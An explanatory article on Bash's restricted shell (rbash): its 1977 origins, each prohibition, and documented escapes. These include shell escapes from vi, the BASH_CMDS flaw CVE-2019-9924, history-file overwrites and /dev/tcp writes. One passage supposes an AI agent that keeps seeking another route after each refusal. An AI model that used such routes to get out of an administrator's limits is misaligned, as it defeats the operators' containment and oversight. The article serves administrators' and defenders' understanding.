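# Bash's restricted mode as a limit on what commands can do

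## What a restricted shell is and where it came from

A shell is the program that reads the commands a person types at a Unix or Linux terminal and carries them out. A restricted shell does the same job but refuses certain operations. Bash, the usual shell on Linux systems, has a restricted mode, often called rbash. GNU, the free-software project behind Bash, says the mode's purpose is to provide an environment "more controlled than the standard shell". An administrator can use it to let someone log in and run a few programs without giving them full use of the command line.

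A user in restricted mode who types three ordinary commands meets three refusals:

```
$ cd /tmp
rbash: cd: restricted
$ /bin/date
rbash: /bin/date: restricted: cannot specify `/' in command names
$ echo hello > note.txt
rbash: note.txt: restricted: cannot redirect output
```

The first command would move to another directory, the second would run the program that prints the date, using the full location of its file, and the third would save a word in a new file. The same refusals appear in Debian's *rsh.right*, a copy of the results that Bash's developers expect when they test the mode. Plain `date` would probably have worked if the administrator had left that program available, and so would `echo hello` without the instruction to save the word in a file.

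### What happens to a typed line

The Open Group (2024), a consortium that publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems with the engineering body IEEE, defines the shell as a command language interpreter. Its basic job has changed little since the 1970s. *PWB UNIX Edition 1 Section 1 May77* (1977), a Bell Labs manual for an early edition of Unix, describes for newcomers how the shell takes a typed line, splits it into a command name (always the first word) and arguments, and executes the command.

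Most commands are external programs, which are executable files that the shell starts as separate processes. A process is a running program with its own memory and its own current directory, where it looks for files by default. The shell is the parent of each process it starts, and the new process is its child. When the child finishes, the shell prompts for the next line.

A smaller number of commands are builtins, which the shell carries out itself. `cd` has to be a builtin because every process has its own current directory, so a child process that changed its directory would not change the shell's. The *Manual of the PWB (aka Mashey) Shell* (1977) already lists `cd` among the commands that the shell performs without starting a new process.

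To start an external program, the shell first has to find its file. If the name contains a slash, as `/bin/date` does, the shell treats it as a location and looks nowhere else. Otherwise, it searches a list of directories in order and runs the first match. Bash keeps this list in the variable `PATH`. The 1977 shell kept it in `$p`, which by default listed the current directory, then `/bin`, then `/usr/bin`. If an administrator cuts the list down to one directory holding five programs, those are the only external programs users can run by plain name, but they can still run others by using a name with a slash.

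PATH is an environment variable, a named piece of text that a process passes to the programs it starts. Other environment variables record settings such as the user's preferred editor. Startup files, such as `.profile` in the user's home directory, usually set environment variables. They contain commands that a shell runs before it shows its first prompt.

The `>` in the session above is output redirection. It sends what a command would have printed on the screen to a file, creating the file if it doesn't exist and emptying it if it does, while `>>` adds to the end of the file. The shell itself opens the file before the command runs, so even `echo`, which only prints its arguments, can be used to write a file.

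The operating system checks file permissions whichever shell the user has. Every file and directory has an owner and a record of who may read, write or execute it. As Bell Labs explained in 1977, changing the current directory does not change the permissions a user has from login, and restricted mode does not change them either. A user who cannot `cd` into a directory may still have permission to read the files there, and so may the programs that user runs.

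### Starting restricted mode

Bash starts in restricted mode when someone runs it under the name `rbash` or with the option `-r` or its longer form `--restricted`. `rbash` is normally a link, another name for the same Bash file, and Bash checks which name it was started under. An administrator can apply the mode from login by making `rbash` the account's login shell. The command `set -r` restricts a shell that is already running. Debian's copy of *rsh.tests*, a script from the test suite of Bash 2.05a, uses this command and then attempts a series of forbidden operations, which a comment marks as expected errors.

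Bash enforces the rules only after it has read its startup files. An administrator normally uses a startup file to set PATH and move the user into a suitable directory. The rules forbid both, so the mode would be awkward to set up if they applied sooner. However, anyone who can edit the startup files can run commands before the rules apply.

### From PWB/UNIX to Bash

The restricted shell first appeared in PWB/UNIX, the Programmer's Workbench edition of Unix that Bell Labs documented in May 1977. It was called `rsh` and was already just a link to the ordinary shell. Users could not change directory, alter `$p`, put a slash in a command name, redirect output with `>` or `>>`, or use `next`, a command that made the shell take its input from somewhere else. According to Bell Labs, these restrictions together locked users into the login directory, limited them to commands in the listed directories,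 and stopped them from creating or modifying files directly. Its stated purpose in the manual was to provide execution environments with "more controlled" capabilities, which is close to GNU's wording today.

In that first version, when a restricted user ran a shell script, the ordinary shell executed it without restrictions. This was deliberate, though it looks like a security hole. It let administrators write scripts with the full power of the shell and offer them to users as a limited menu.

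The same manual entry ends by describing a preferable design, in which the shell would run `.profile` as an ordinary shell, changing directory if necessary, and become restricted only afterward. Because the restrictions instead applied from the start, the user stayed in the login directory. The shell also looked there for `.path`, the file that set the list of command directories. A Unix user of the time ordinarily owned the login directory and could alter anything in it. The ban on redirection kept the shell from overwriting `.path`, but an available program that could write files might still do so.

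System III, a later AT&T release of Unix, changed the rules to begin after `.profile` runs. According to its May 1980 manual entry, preserved as Typewritten Software's *rsh(1)* (1980), a user who interrupts `.profile` is logged out instead of getting a prompt. `next` was no longer on the list of prohibitions, which left four. According to the entry, whoever writes the `.profile` now has complete control over what the user can do, and should leave the user in an appropriate directory, "probably not the login directory". The arrangement for scripts remained, on the condition that the user not have permission both to write and to execute files in the same directory.

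Stephen Bourne's rewrite of the Unix shell, the ancestor of Bash, came out with Version 7 Unix in 1979. It had an undocumented restricted mode, according to O'Reilly's *Restricted Shells*, and users on Usenet were still working out what it did four years later. Goldfarb (1983), in *Does 4.1BSD have a restricted shell?*, reported that the Berkeley version of Unix included the code for the mode, and that an administrator only had to add one line to the source to switch it on. kalash (1983), replying in the same thread, had evidently got it working with the `-r` option alone, and thought it almost useless because the user could still change PATH. The two accounts don't quite agree, and may describe different builds. Harris (1983) then read the Version 7 code and found that it enforced every System III prohibition except the one on setting PATH. He guessed that the designers expected `.profile`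 to make PATH read-only, which would have closed the gap, but without documentation few administrators could have known to do this.

The details continued to vary between manufacturers. De Wit (1988), in *Restricted shell*, recorded a session much like the one above on a machine running Ultrix, Digital Equipment Corporation's Unix. After de Wit typed `set -r`, the shell refused `cd` three times and refused `/bin/ls`, but it ran plain `ls`. Khaw (1988), in *ultrix sh "set -r"*, pointed out that Sun's shell did not accept `set -r` and instead checked whether the environment variable `SHELL` began with "r".

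AT&T built the KornShell on Bourne's code. AT&T's *sh.m* (1987), the source of the KornShell manual page, documents a restricted version with the same stated purpose of providing more controlled capabilities. Bash, which the GNU project first released in 1989 as a free replacement for the Bourne shell, has a restricted mode that keeps the four System III prohibitions and adds quite a few more, most of them to stop users from getting around the original four with Bash's newer features. Tribblix's *RSH(8)* still documents the Bourne version for a present-day system descended from Sun's Unix, with essentially the same prohibitions as in 1980.

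The name `rsh` has caused trouble since the early 1980s, because Berkeley gave it to a different program, the remote shell, which runs a command on another computer over a network. In *Restricted Shell*, French (1989) told an administrator who wanted a restricted shell on a Sun machine that the name was already taken on any networked system, and that `sh -r` would do instead. IBM's Unix avoids the clash by capitalizing the name as `Rsh` (IBM, *Rsh command*), and Bash avoids it by using the name `rbash`.

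### Whom administrators wanted to restrict

The requests that administrators posted in the 1980s were mostly modest. Berger (1986), in *Restricted cshell?*, wanted to keep users in their home directories while still letting them send mail and read news. He hoped to avoid the heavier alternative of copying most of the system's standard directories into a separate, closed-off file tree. The administrator whom French answered trusted their guest a good deal and wanted only to discourage "poking around". Heilpern (1988), in *Restricted shell*, had in mind someone who uses a computer to operate automated equipment, but admitted that he could not see why such a person needed a shell when a well-written control program would do.

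People disagreed from early on about whether the mode was secure. *Is the restricted shell really secure?* (McFerrin, 1984), written by an administrator at AT&T, argued that it could be if everything around it was set up carefully. McFerrin recommended that PATH lead only to a directory of permitted commands, that the user have no access to that directory, and that important variables be read-only. He also recommended running each permitted command through a small script that checked its arguments and rejected any that pointed to other parts of the file system. The shell's own rule about slashes applies only to a command's name, not to its arguments, so the security of McFerrin's setup depended largely on checks he had written himself.

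De Bra (1988), writing from AT&T's research laboratory in *Restricted shell*, thought the restricted shell was dying out because it was so easy to bypass, but declined to explain how in front of a large audience. A contributor to *Protecting against downloads*, a 1990 discussion of public-access Unix systems, still recommended it as an effective way to control what users do, though the oldest. O'Reilly says restricted shells are rare because they are difficult to set up correctly, which is a milder explanation than De Bra's. The two explanations may be similar, given the length of McFerrin's instructions.

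The POSIX standard leaves out `rsh` because, according to its notes on omitted utilities, the shell does not provide the level of security that "historical documentation" implies (The Open Group, 2013). ItLeaves out `red`, a restricted text editor that some systems offered alongside `rsh`, on similar grounds. The objection is as much to how the shell was described as to the shell itself. A restricted shell may work well for discouraging a trusted guest from poking around and still be less secure than an administrator would expect after reading in a manual that it locks users in.

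Containment means keeping a user or program within stated limits even when it tries to exceed them. This is harder when the user or program is more determined, so much depends on what the restricted user is likely to try. It helps to distinguish three degrees of determination.

- **One that makes a mistake** has no aim of crossing the limits. Heilpern's equipment operator types the wrong directory, or a script written for another machine tries to overwrite a file. One refusal settles the matter.
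- **One that tries the obvious** carries on after a refusal, but only with what an ordinary user of the system would think of next, such as another name for the same program or a feature listed in a program's help text. French's correspondent could expect about this much from a curious guest.
- **One that searches for a way out** works through every program and setting within reach, learns from each refusal, and needs to succeed only once. The operator of a public-access system, open to strangers, has to reckon with someone like this.

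These degrees describe what someone or something tries to do, regardless of motive, so they apply to programs as well as people. This includes AI agents, in which a language model chooses shell commands that are then run. An agent that keeps looking for another way to do a task after each refusal belongs in the last group, even if the task is harmless.

The middle group can be harder to restrict than it sounds. In 1988 the operator of RaiderNet, a public-access system in Murfreesboro, Tennessee, who signed as Bob, set up his restricted users in the standard way. Their PATH contained a single directory with a few commands, including the text editor `vi` and the news reader `vnews`. He then found that users could run shell commands from inside either program and do whatever they liked within the limits of "normal system security", meaning file permissions. Running shell commands is a standard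 feature of `vi`, so users did not have to search for a loophole. Bob knew about `red`, but hated to confine his users to it.

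## The rules that limit which programs can run

Bob's users on RaiderNet could start only a few programs by name, because their PATH held a single directory. Most of the rules in Bash's restricted mode protect that kind of arrangement. *The Restricted Shell*, the Bash manual's chapter on restricted mode, lists fifteen things the shell disallows. Ten of them affect which programs a user can start or where the shell finds its commands. Three of those ten, the bans on changing directory, altering PATH and putting a slash in a command name, date from 1977. The other seven each apply to a particular builtin.

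### From a typed word to a running program

GNU's *Command Search and Execution* describes how ordinary Bash finds the program for a command name. Debian's *execute_cmd.c*, the Bash 5.3 source file that carries out commands, shows where restricted mode adds a check. Bash processes a simple command in the following order.

1. Bash expands the line. It replaces `$HOME` with the value of that variable and `*.log` with the names of matching files, for example, and it removes quotation marks. The first word of the result is the command name.
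2. Bash looks for a function with that name. A function is a group of shell commands that a user or a startup file has stored under a name.
3. If there is no such function, Bash looks for a builtin.
4. If there is no builtin either, the command must be an external program. In restricted mode, Bash now refuses the command if its name contains a slash.
5. Bash looks up the name in a table of program locations, which saves it from searching for the same program again and again.
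6. If the table has no entry for the name, Bash searches the directories in PATH in order and adds the first match to the table.
7. Bash creates a child process, in which the operating system runs the file.

Bash checks a command name for slashes only after looking for a matching function or builtin. This order makes little difference for functions, because Bash puts each command inside a function through the same steps. Outside POSIX mode, Bash 5.3 will run a function whose name contains a slash, although according to the manual, Bash searches for functions only when the name has no slash. Defining a function called `/bin/date` gains the user nothing, because the commands inside it are still restricted.

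A few builtins can start a program, load code or change where Bash looks for programs. Bash runs them in step 3, so the slash check in step 4 does not cover their arguments. Each of these builtins therefore needs its own rule.

### An account for reading logs

Suppose a company wants its support staff to read a web server's logs and do nothing else on the machine. The administrator creates an account with `rbash` as its login shell, and a directory called `/opt/logtools` with links to four programs. `ls` lists files, `tail` prints the end of a file, `grep` finds the lines that contain a given text, and `less` shows a file one screen at a time. A startup file that the staff cannot edit sets PATH to `/opt/logtools` and changes the working directory to `/var/log/web`, where the staff can read files but not write them. This follows GNU's advice to limit PATH to a few verified commands and start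 the user in a non-writable directory other than the home directory.

A staff member logs in and types three commands. The first works and prints the last ten lines of the log, which are omitted here.

```
$ tail error.log
$ /usr/bin/tail error.log
rbash: /usr/bin/tail: restricted: cannot specify `/' in command names
$ PATH=$PATH:/usr/bin
rbash: PATH: readonly variable
```

The first command contains nothing to expand, and Bash has no function or builtin called `tail`. The name contains no slash, so it passes the check. The table has no entry for `tail` yet, so Bash searches the one directory in PATH, finds `/opt/logtools/tail`, records that location and runs the file. The next time someone types `tail` in the same session, Bash takes the location from the table.

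Bash applies the rule against slashes only to the command name that the user gives, not to the location where it finds the program. That location contains slashes, so checking it too would make Bash refuse nearly every external program.

Bash refuses the second command at step 4, even though `/usr/bin/tail` may be the program the user just ran through the link. Bash has not yet looked for the file, so it would show the same error if the file did not exist. O'Reilly's *System Security Features*, an older guide, describes the shell as treating files outside the current directory as "not found", but the current message gives the reason for the refusal.

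The third line would add `/usr/bin`, which holds most of a Linux system's programs, to the end of PATH. It only assigns a value to a variable, so Bash has no program to look up. Bash makes PATH read-only when it enters restricted mode, and it refuses this assignment as it would for any read-only variable. This is why the message does not contain the word "restricted".

If the user types plain `date`, Bash prints `rbash: date: command not found`. An ordinary Bash with the same PATH would fail in the same way, so restricted mode is not the cause. Bash returns an exit status, a number that shows how a command ended, of 127 for a program it cannot find and 1, its general failure status, for a name with a slash. An administrator can make the response to a missing program more helpful by defining a function called `command_not_found_handle`, which Bash runs when its search fails. On this account,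 the function could print the names of the four programs.

The staff can use more than four commands, however, because PATH has no effect on `echo`, `pwd` and the dozens of other builtins. For example, `echo *` lists the files in the current directory without `ls`. One of the four programs, `less`, can also start other commands once it is running, as Bob's `vi` can.

### Where the slash check sits

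The check is at the start of `execute_disk_command`, the function in Bash's source code that handles external programs. It consists of one condition, `if (restricted && mbschr (pathname, '/'))`, which is true when the shell is in restricted mode and the name contains a slash. By this point, `pathname` holds the first word of the expanded line. The user can therefore rewrite the typed text in any number of ways without avoiding the check:

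```
$ d=/usr/bin/date
$ $d
rbash: /usr/bin/date: restricted: cannot specify `/' in command names
```

The second line as typed contains no slash. Bash replaces `$d` with its value before it checks the name, and the error message shows the expanded name. The same happens if the user splits the name with quotation marks, writes a pattern that matches the file, or has another command print the name. These are all forms of expansion, which Bash finishes before step 4. A filter that reads a command before the shell expands it would have to predict the result.

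In a pipeline, written with `|`, the output of one command becomes the input of the next. Bash creates a child process for each command in the pipeline before expanding that command, and does the same for a command that the user runs in the background with `&`. The child starts as a copy of the restricted shell, so it performs the same check before it runs any other program.

### PATH and the current directory

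The slash rule would be of little use if users could change PATH. The log reader could add `/usr/bin` to it and then run `date`, or a second shell, by name alone. Bash also lets a user set PATH for a single command by putting the assignment first, as in `PATH=/usr/bin date`. Bash then ignores the table and searches the directories in the temporary PATH, according to GNU's *findcmd.c*, the source file for command searches. Restricted mode makes PATH read-only, so Bash rejects this form of assignment too.

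The rule forbids removing PATH as well as changing it. If PATH is missing or empty, Bash uses the command name as it stands, and the operating system looks for a file of that name in the current directory. An administrator who empties PATH to block all external programs would therefore allow any that the user can place in the current directory. A colon at the beginning or end of PATH, or two colons in a row, creates an empty entry, which Bash also reads as the current directory.

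The ban on `cd` does little to limit programs unless PATH includes the current directory. If the log reader could move to `/usr/bin`, typing `date` there would still fail, because Bash would search only `/opt/logtools`. Typing `./date`, the usual way to run a file in the current directory, would also fail, because restricted mode bans command names that contain a slash. But if PATH included the current directory, users who could change directories could run the programs in every directory they could enter, which helps to explain the ban. It mattered more in 1977, when the shell's default search list began with the current directory.

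The ban on `cd` still has some effect even with a well-chosen `PATH`. A shell that starts in `/var/log/web` stays there, so `tail error.log` always reads the log in that directory. The user can still give `tail` the full path of a file somewhere else.

Bash's optional `autocd` setting lets people change directory by typing only the directory's name. With this setting on, Bash checks just before step 4 whether the word is a directory. If it is, Bash puts `cd` in front of the word and goes back to run that builtin. Restricted mode already refuses `cd`, so the developers did not need a separate rule for `autocd`.

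### Builtins that start programs or load code

The `exec` builtin replaces the shell with another program in the same process. Scripts often use it as their last step, when they no longer need the shell. Restricted mode bans this use because the log reader could otherwise give `exec` the full location of an ordinary shell. The slash check would not apply, because the location would be an argument rather than the command name. The ban is broader than it needs to be, since Bash refuses even `exec tail error.log`, although the log reader may run `tail` in the usual way.

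`command` runs the command named after it, ignoring any function of the same name. Restricted mode allows this, though the rest of the line must still pass the slash check. In 1984, McFerrin advised putting small scripts in front of the permitted programs to check their arguments. Functions in a startup file would be a weaker safeguard, because a user could skip them by typing `command` first.

With the option `-p`, `command` searches a standard list of directories instead of PATH. POSIX provides the option so that scripts can find the system's standard programs even if someone has set PATH badly. In restricted mode, it would let the log reader run `date` and many other programs without typing a slash or changing PATH, so Bash refuses it. To save work, Bash 5.3 normally handles `command` before reaching the builtin, but in restricted mode it leaves a line with `-p` for the builtin to reject.

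The `.` builtin, also called `source`, reads a file of shell commands and runs them in the current shell. In restricted mode, the file name must not contain a slash. Debian's *source.def*, the code for this builtin in Bash 5.3, shows that Bash then searches PATH for a readable file of that name and, if it finds none, tries the current directory. Restricted mode also blocks the `-p` option, which supplies a different list of directories to search.

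These two limits on `.` seem to protect less than the other rules do. Without them, a user could have Bash read commands from any file the user had permission to read, but the same restricted shell would run those commands. A line that gave a program's full path would still fail, as it does at the prompt. The limits do keep the shell from reading commands from files that the administrator never meant to be used that way, much as the 1977 ban on `next` did.

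The `enable` builtin manages Bash's builtins. Its `-f` option loads a new builtin from a file of compiled code, and its `-d` option removes a builtin loaded that way. Restricted mode refuses both. Loading a builtin could do more damage than starting a program, because the code runs inside the shell's own process and could change anything in its memory, including the setting that makes the shell restricted. Refusing `-d` prevents the user from removing an extra builtin that an administrator loads at login.

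The other rule stops restricted users from switching disabled builtins back on. An administrator can put `enable -n` in a startup file to switch off builtins that the account does not need. Debian's *enable.def* shows that restricted users can switch off more builtins but cannot undo it. They gain little by doing this, since Bash treats the name of a disabled builtin as that of an external program and looks for it in the table and in PATH.

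### The table of locations

Bash normally fills the table itself. The `hash` builtin displays it, and `hash -p` lets a user add an entry by hand, pairing a command name with a location. Programmers can use this to try a different version of a program without changing PATH.

This option is dangerous in a restricted shell because a user could attach a name with no slash to any program on the machine. The name would pass the check in step 4, and Bash would find the entry in step 5 without searching PATH. Bash therefore has to check the location for slashes when the user adds the entry. A check at step 5 would also reject the entries that Bash adds itself, since their locations contain slashes too.

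When a user sets a command's location with `hash -p`, restricted mode refuses any location that contains a slash. In Debian's copy of the Bash 4.4 source code, this is the only condition. A location without a slash can still refer to a file in the current directory, which may not be in PATH. Debian's *hash.def*, from Bash 5.3, also requires a search of PATH to find an executable file with the given name. GNU's *hash.def*, from a 2026 development version, has both conditions.

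### A second way into the table

Later versions of Bash had another way to add an entry besides `hash -p`. They have an array variable called `BASH_CMDS` that presents the table, with each program's location stored under the command's name. If a user assigns a value to one of the array's elements, Bash changes the table to match.

For years, restricted mode placed no limit on such assignments. The slash check for `hash -p` was in the code for the `hash` builtin, and assigning to the array did not use that code. CentOS's *bash-4.4-cve-2019-9924.patch* (2019), which corrects that Linux distribution's version of Bash, shows that the function handling an assignment had passed the new location to the table without examining it. A user could therefore attach a plain name to any program and run it, which the rule on `hash -p` was meant to prevent.

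The flaw is known as CVE-2019-9924, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Arunesh (2019), in *CVE-2019-9924 bash*, recorded for the software company Red Hat that the flaw let a user run any command with the permissions of the shell. The log reader would not have become an administrator, and file permissions would still have applied. But the log reader could have started an ordinary, unrestricted shell and used it to run programs other than the four allowed.

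According to GNU's *rbash trivial restriction bypass with BASH_CMDS*, the page for the original report, Bash's developers marked the BASH_CMDS problem as done on 23 February 2016. They released the fix in version 4.4-beta2, a test release. GNU (2016) described it in one sentence of the release notes, in a list that also covered memory leaks and the display of prompts. The original report stayed private until March 2019.

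Linux distributions often keep an older version of a program for years and copy important corrections into it one at a time. This correction did not reach every distribution. During a security audit in October 2018, Andrew Zonenberg found the flaw in a fully updated Ubuntu 14.04 system, a release with long-term support, and used it to escape `rbash`. He reported it to Ubuntu in *BASH_CMDS is writable in restricted bash shells*, noting that Bash's developers had already fixed the problem. He knew of no CVE number for it. Distributors use these numbers to track security problems, so the lack of one may partly explain why they overlooked the correction.

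The flaw received its number in March 2019, and the corrected packages followed over the next year and a half.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Bash's developers mark the original report as done |
| October 2018 | Zonenberg uses the flaw on a fully updated Ubuntu 14.04 system |
| 22 March 2019 | The CVE entry appears |
| July 2019 | Ubuntu prepares a correction for version 16.04 |
| March 2020 | Red Hat corrects Enterprise Linux 7 |
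| August and September 2020 | Red Hat corrects older releases of version 7 that have extended support |

Some supported systems therefore got the fix more than four and a half years after Bash's developers finished it. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5, which was older than any of them, never had the problem because its version of Bash did not include `BASH_CMDS`.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-9924* (2019) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high. But Red Hat rated it moderate, reasoning that nobody should rely on a restricted shell alone for security.

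There was also some confusion over what the CVE number covered. Riccardo Schirone, who commented on both companies' records, noticed that people had reported two different problems with `BASH_CMDS` to Bash's mailing list in 2017. Fedora 29 and Ubuntu 18.10 were safe from only one of them. He later concluded that the other was probably not a real security concern, because it arose in an account whose PATH included the current directory, and he thought that setting made the whole arrangement flawed. The CVE number therefore applies only to the problem that Zonenberg had found.

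Distributors copied different corrections into their older versions of Bash. Google's *bash 4.3 CVE 2019 9924.patch* (2019), which preserves a version prepared in July 2019, only rejects locations that contain a slash. The CentOS version also requires a search of PATH to find the program, as Bash 5.3 does for `hash -p`. Neither would help an account with the current directory in its PATH, since a program in that directory would count as permitted.

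### Why each route needs its own rule

An administrator who sets up the log-reading account wants the staff to be able to run only these four programs. Bash has no single check that enforces this. It checks the name that the user gives, then relies on separate rules to stop the user from changing which program that name runs. With `BASH_CMDS`, two features could change the same table, but a rule restricted only one of them.

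Bash might have avoided the problem by comparing each program's location with the directories in PATH immediately before running it, and refusing anything outside them. This check would work whether an entry in the table came from `hash -p`, `BASH_CMDS` or a feature nobody had thought of yet. It would not cover code that `enable -f` loads into the shell itself, so it could not replace all ten rules, but there would be fewer places where a missing rule lets the user escape the restrictions.

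Under the present design, the developers have to consider restricted mode whenever they add a way to find or load something, and sometimes they do so only later. `enable` had a gap much like the one in `BASH_CMDS`. If a user gives `enable` a name that is not a builtin, Bash normally tries to load a builtin of that name from a file, as though the user had typed `-f`. The ban on `-f` applied only when the user typed the option, so it did not cover this shorthand. The developers later added a separate test, which is in Bash 5.3.

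Restricted mode has also gained rules as Bash has gained features. An older edition of *The Restricted Shell* lists thirteen prohibitions, two fewer than the current one. One of the additions is the ban on using `-p` with the `.` builtin, an option that did not exist in Bash 5.0, as another copy of Debian's *source.def* shows. In May 2024, a programmer proposed a different way to choose where `.` looks for files, using a new variable called `BASH_SOURCE_PATH`. One of the proposal's eight patches, *shell* (Moreira, 2024), added a single line of code to make the variable read-only in restricted mode "for the same reasons why PATH is restricted". Bash 5.3 has the `-p` option and its ban, and its code for `.` does not use the proposed variable.

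## The rules on writing files, inherited settings and leaving restricted mode

The manual's other five prohibitions stop users from writing files through the shell, bringing in settings from outside and turning restricted mode off. The rule that stops users from changing `PATH` also covers `HISTFILE`, `SHELL`, `ENV` and `BASH_ENV`.

### Output redirection

Someone using the log-reading account might want to save the result of a search:

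```
$ grep timeout error.log > found.txt
rbash: found.txt: restricted: cannot redirect output
```

Bash stops before it opens the file, so `grep` never runs and an existing `found.txt` keeps its contents. GNU's *redir.c*, the source file for redirection, shows that the check depends on the operator, not the file. So `2>/dev/null`, the usual way to hide error messages, fails even though the system discards everything sent to `/dev/null`.

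The ban on redirecting output covers `>`, `>>` and four other operators. `>|` overwrites a file even when `noclobber`, a setting that protects existing files, is on. `<>` opens a file for both reading and writing, and `&>` and `>&` send normal output and error messages to the same file.

`>&` has a second use, which Bash still allows because it doesn't open a new file. In `2>&1`, it sends error messages wherever normal output is already going. The 2 and 1 are file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files and connections.

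This exception once allowed restricted users to send data over a network. Bash treats a name such as `/dev/tcp/example.org/80` in a redirection as a request to connect to another computer. In February 2018, Blake Burkhart told Chet Ramey, who maintains Bash, that a restricted shell refused to open a connection with `<>` but allowed it with `<`, the operator for reading. The user could then write to the connection through its descriptor. The operating system blocks writes to an ordinary file opened only for reading, but network connections have no read-only form. Ramey concluded that the only real fix was to ban these connections in restricted mode. Bash 5.0 did so, according to GNU's *CHANGES 5.0*, though the manual's list still does not mention the ban.

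### The history file

Writing a file does not itself start a program, but it can help a user get around the restrictions later. Bash runs startup files before it applies the restrictions, so a user who can add a line to one of them can have that line run unrestricted at the next login. A user can get a similar effect by changing the list of keys that an SSH server accepts for the account, or a script that the user is allowed to run.

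Bash can also write files without redirection. It keeps a history of the commands the user types and, at the end of a session, saves them in the file named by `HISTFILE`, normally `.bash_history` in the home directory. The `history` builtin can save them sooner, or in another file that the user names. In Bash 5.0, a restricted user could use either method to write to any file the account had permission to change, and could choose the text by typing it as a command.

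Diffie (2020), in *Potential restricted bash escape by modifying history file*, reported the problem on 30 April 2020 and thought that most restricted accounts were vulnerable to it. Ramey (2020) replied the next day that Diffie's examples all came from a "poorly configured restricted shell", but agreed that both routes were worth closing. GNU's advice to start the user in a non-writable directory would not have been enough, because the user could still have given `history` the full path of a startup file in the home directory. An administrator would also have had to remove the user's write permission on the startup files.

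Bash 5.1, released in December 2020, closed both routes. GNU lists `HISTFILE` as read-only in a restricted shell from that version. This matters because at logout Bash writes to the file `HISTFILE` names, even if the user never runs `history`. The other rule stops `history` from reading or writing a file whose name contains a slash. The builtin's source code, GNU's *history.def*, applies the same check when it takes the name from `HISTFILE`. Plain `history -w`, which saves the history before logout, therefore fails if `HISTFILE` contains a full path, as it usually does.

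The rule still allows filenames without a slash. RelunSec pointed out in a post to a security mailing list that a user whose shell starts in a writable home directory can therefore overwrite a startup file there. This would not work on the log-reading account, because the staff cannot write to the starting directory or leave it.

A non-writable directory can still be unsafe if it contains symbolic links, which are names that lead to files elsewhere. If the log directory contained a link to a startup file, `history` could write to that file using the link's name, which has no slash. A development version of *The Restricted Shell* now warns administrators not to allow symbolic links in the starting directory.

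### Settings from the environment

For a remote login, the SSH server normally passes environment variables to the shell, and it may accept some of them from the user's computer. Bash reads the variables before it reads its startup files.

According to the manual, a restricted shell does not import functions at startup. Bash can put the text of a function in an environment variable so that another Bash process can import it. Since functions take precedence over programs, an imported function called `date` would otherwise run in place of the `date` program when a startup file called it, before the restrictions began.

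In October 2014, a user of Bash 4.2 reported that `rbash` imported function definitions from the environment, although the manual said it would not. Ramey (2014), in *Environment parsed for Functions when invoked as rbash*, called this a documentation mistake and said that Bash had never behaved as described, because it reads the environment before the restrictions begin. He added that the restricted shell "isn't actually all that restricted, anyway". The Bash 5.3 manual still lists the rule. Administrators would do well to test whether their own version follows it, or to clear the environment before Bash starts. Since version 4.4, anyone who compiles Bash can also leave out function importing.

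The manual also says that a restricted Bash ignores any value of `SHELLOPTS` it inherits from the environment. This variable lists the shell options that are on, and an ordinary Bash that inherits it turns on the same options as it starts. One option, `xtrace`, prints each command before running it, with a prefix taken from the variable `PS4`. Bash expands the prefix each time, and the expansion can itself run a command. Someone who controlled both variables could therefore make Bash run a command while it was still reading its startup files.

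GNU called this use of `PS4` a security hole, and since version 4.4 Bash has ignored any `PS4` value in the environment when it runs as root. Other accounts can still inherit `PS4`, so ignoring `SHELLOPTS` helps to protect them. Ramey's point about the order of events might also apply to `SHELLOPTS`, although his reply concerned only functions.

`SHELL`, `ENV` and `BASH_ENV` matter because of what the restricted shell passes on to other programs.

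- `SHELL` gives the location of the user's login shell. Editors and other programs read it when they need to start a shell for the user. If it names `rbash` and the user cannot change it, a program that follows it starts another restricted shell.
- `ENV` names a startup file for an interactive Bash in POSIX mode, the mode Bash uses when someone starts it as `sh`. Some other shells read it too.
- `BASH_ENV` names a file that Bash reads before it runs a script.

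Of these variables, `BASH_ENV` is the most important to protect on an account with permitted scripts. Restricted mode still runs scripts in an unrestricted shell, as the 1977 version did. If users could set `BASH_ENV` to their own file, that shell would run their commands before the administrator's script. The code around Moreira's proposed patch shows how Bash prevents this. The function that starts restricted mode makes `ENV`, `BASH_ENV` and `HISTFILE` read-only, then sets the internal variable that the other checks use.

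### The off switch

In restricted mode, Bash refuses to run `set +r` or `shopt -u restricted_shell`. In an ordinary shell, `set +` followed by a letter turns an option off, so `set +r` would be the natural way to end the mode that `set -r` starts. The `shopt` command changes a second group of options, and `shopt -u restricted_shell` would turn off the one that records whether the shell is restricted. If Bash accepted either command, a user could avoid every other rule by typing it first.

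Users can leave a restricted shell by typing `exit`. This ends the session if `rbash` is the login shell, but if someone started `rbash` from an ordinary shell, as Diffie did when testing the history problem, it returns them to that shell. An administrator who starts `rbash` from another shell's startup file should therefore use `exec`, so that `rbash` replaces the unrestricted shell and `exit` can't return to it.

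### What restricted mode leaves open

Each of these rules closes a particular route and leaves related actions possible.

| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No output redirection to files | Creating or changing files with the shell's own operators | Reading files with `<`, and writing through a permitted program |
| `HISTFILE` is read-only | Choosing where Bash saves the history at logout | Saving the history in the administrator's chosen file |
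| No slash in a file name given to `history` | Saving the history in another directory | Using a file in the current directory, if permissions allow |
| No functions imported at startup | Replacing commands that the startup files use | Defining functions after login |
| `SHELLOPTS` ignored at startup | Turning on options before the startup files run | Turning on most options after login |
| `SHELL` is read-only | Directing other programs to an ordinary shell | Using a program that ignores `SHELL` |
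| `ENV` and `BASH_ENV` are read-only | Choosing commands for a later shell to run as it starts | Setting most other environment variables |
| `set +r` and `shopt -u restricted_shell` refused | Turning off the mode in the current shell | Starting another shell from a permitted program |

Restricted mode does little to stop users from reading files. On the log-reading account, `tail /etc/os-release` prints the end of a file that describes the Linux version, because the slash rule ignores arguments. Users can read the same file without any external program:

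```
$ while read -r line; do echo "$line"; done < /etc/os-release
```

This loop reads and prints one line at a time, using only builtins and input redirection. If the company keeps customer records on the same machine, it has to protect them with file permissions, because keeping `cat` and other programs that print files out of PATH would not be enough. The ban on reading history files in other directories also protects little, since users can read those files in other ways.

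As the loop shows, users can still program in Bash. They can define functions, do arithmetic, repeat commands and connect permitted programs in pipelines. They can also give a program several lines of typed text as input, called a here-document. For a long here-document, even a restricted shell writes a temporary file, but it deletes the file's name before the program reads the text, so the user has no file to keep.

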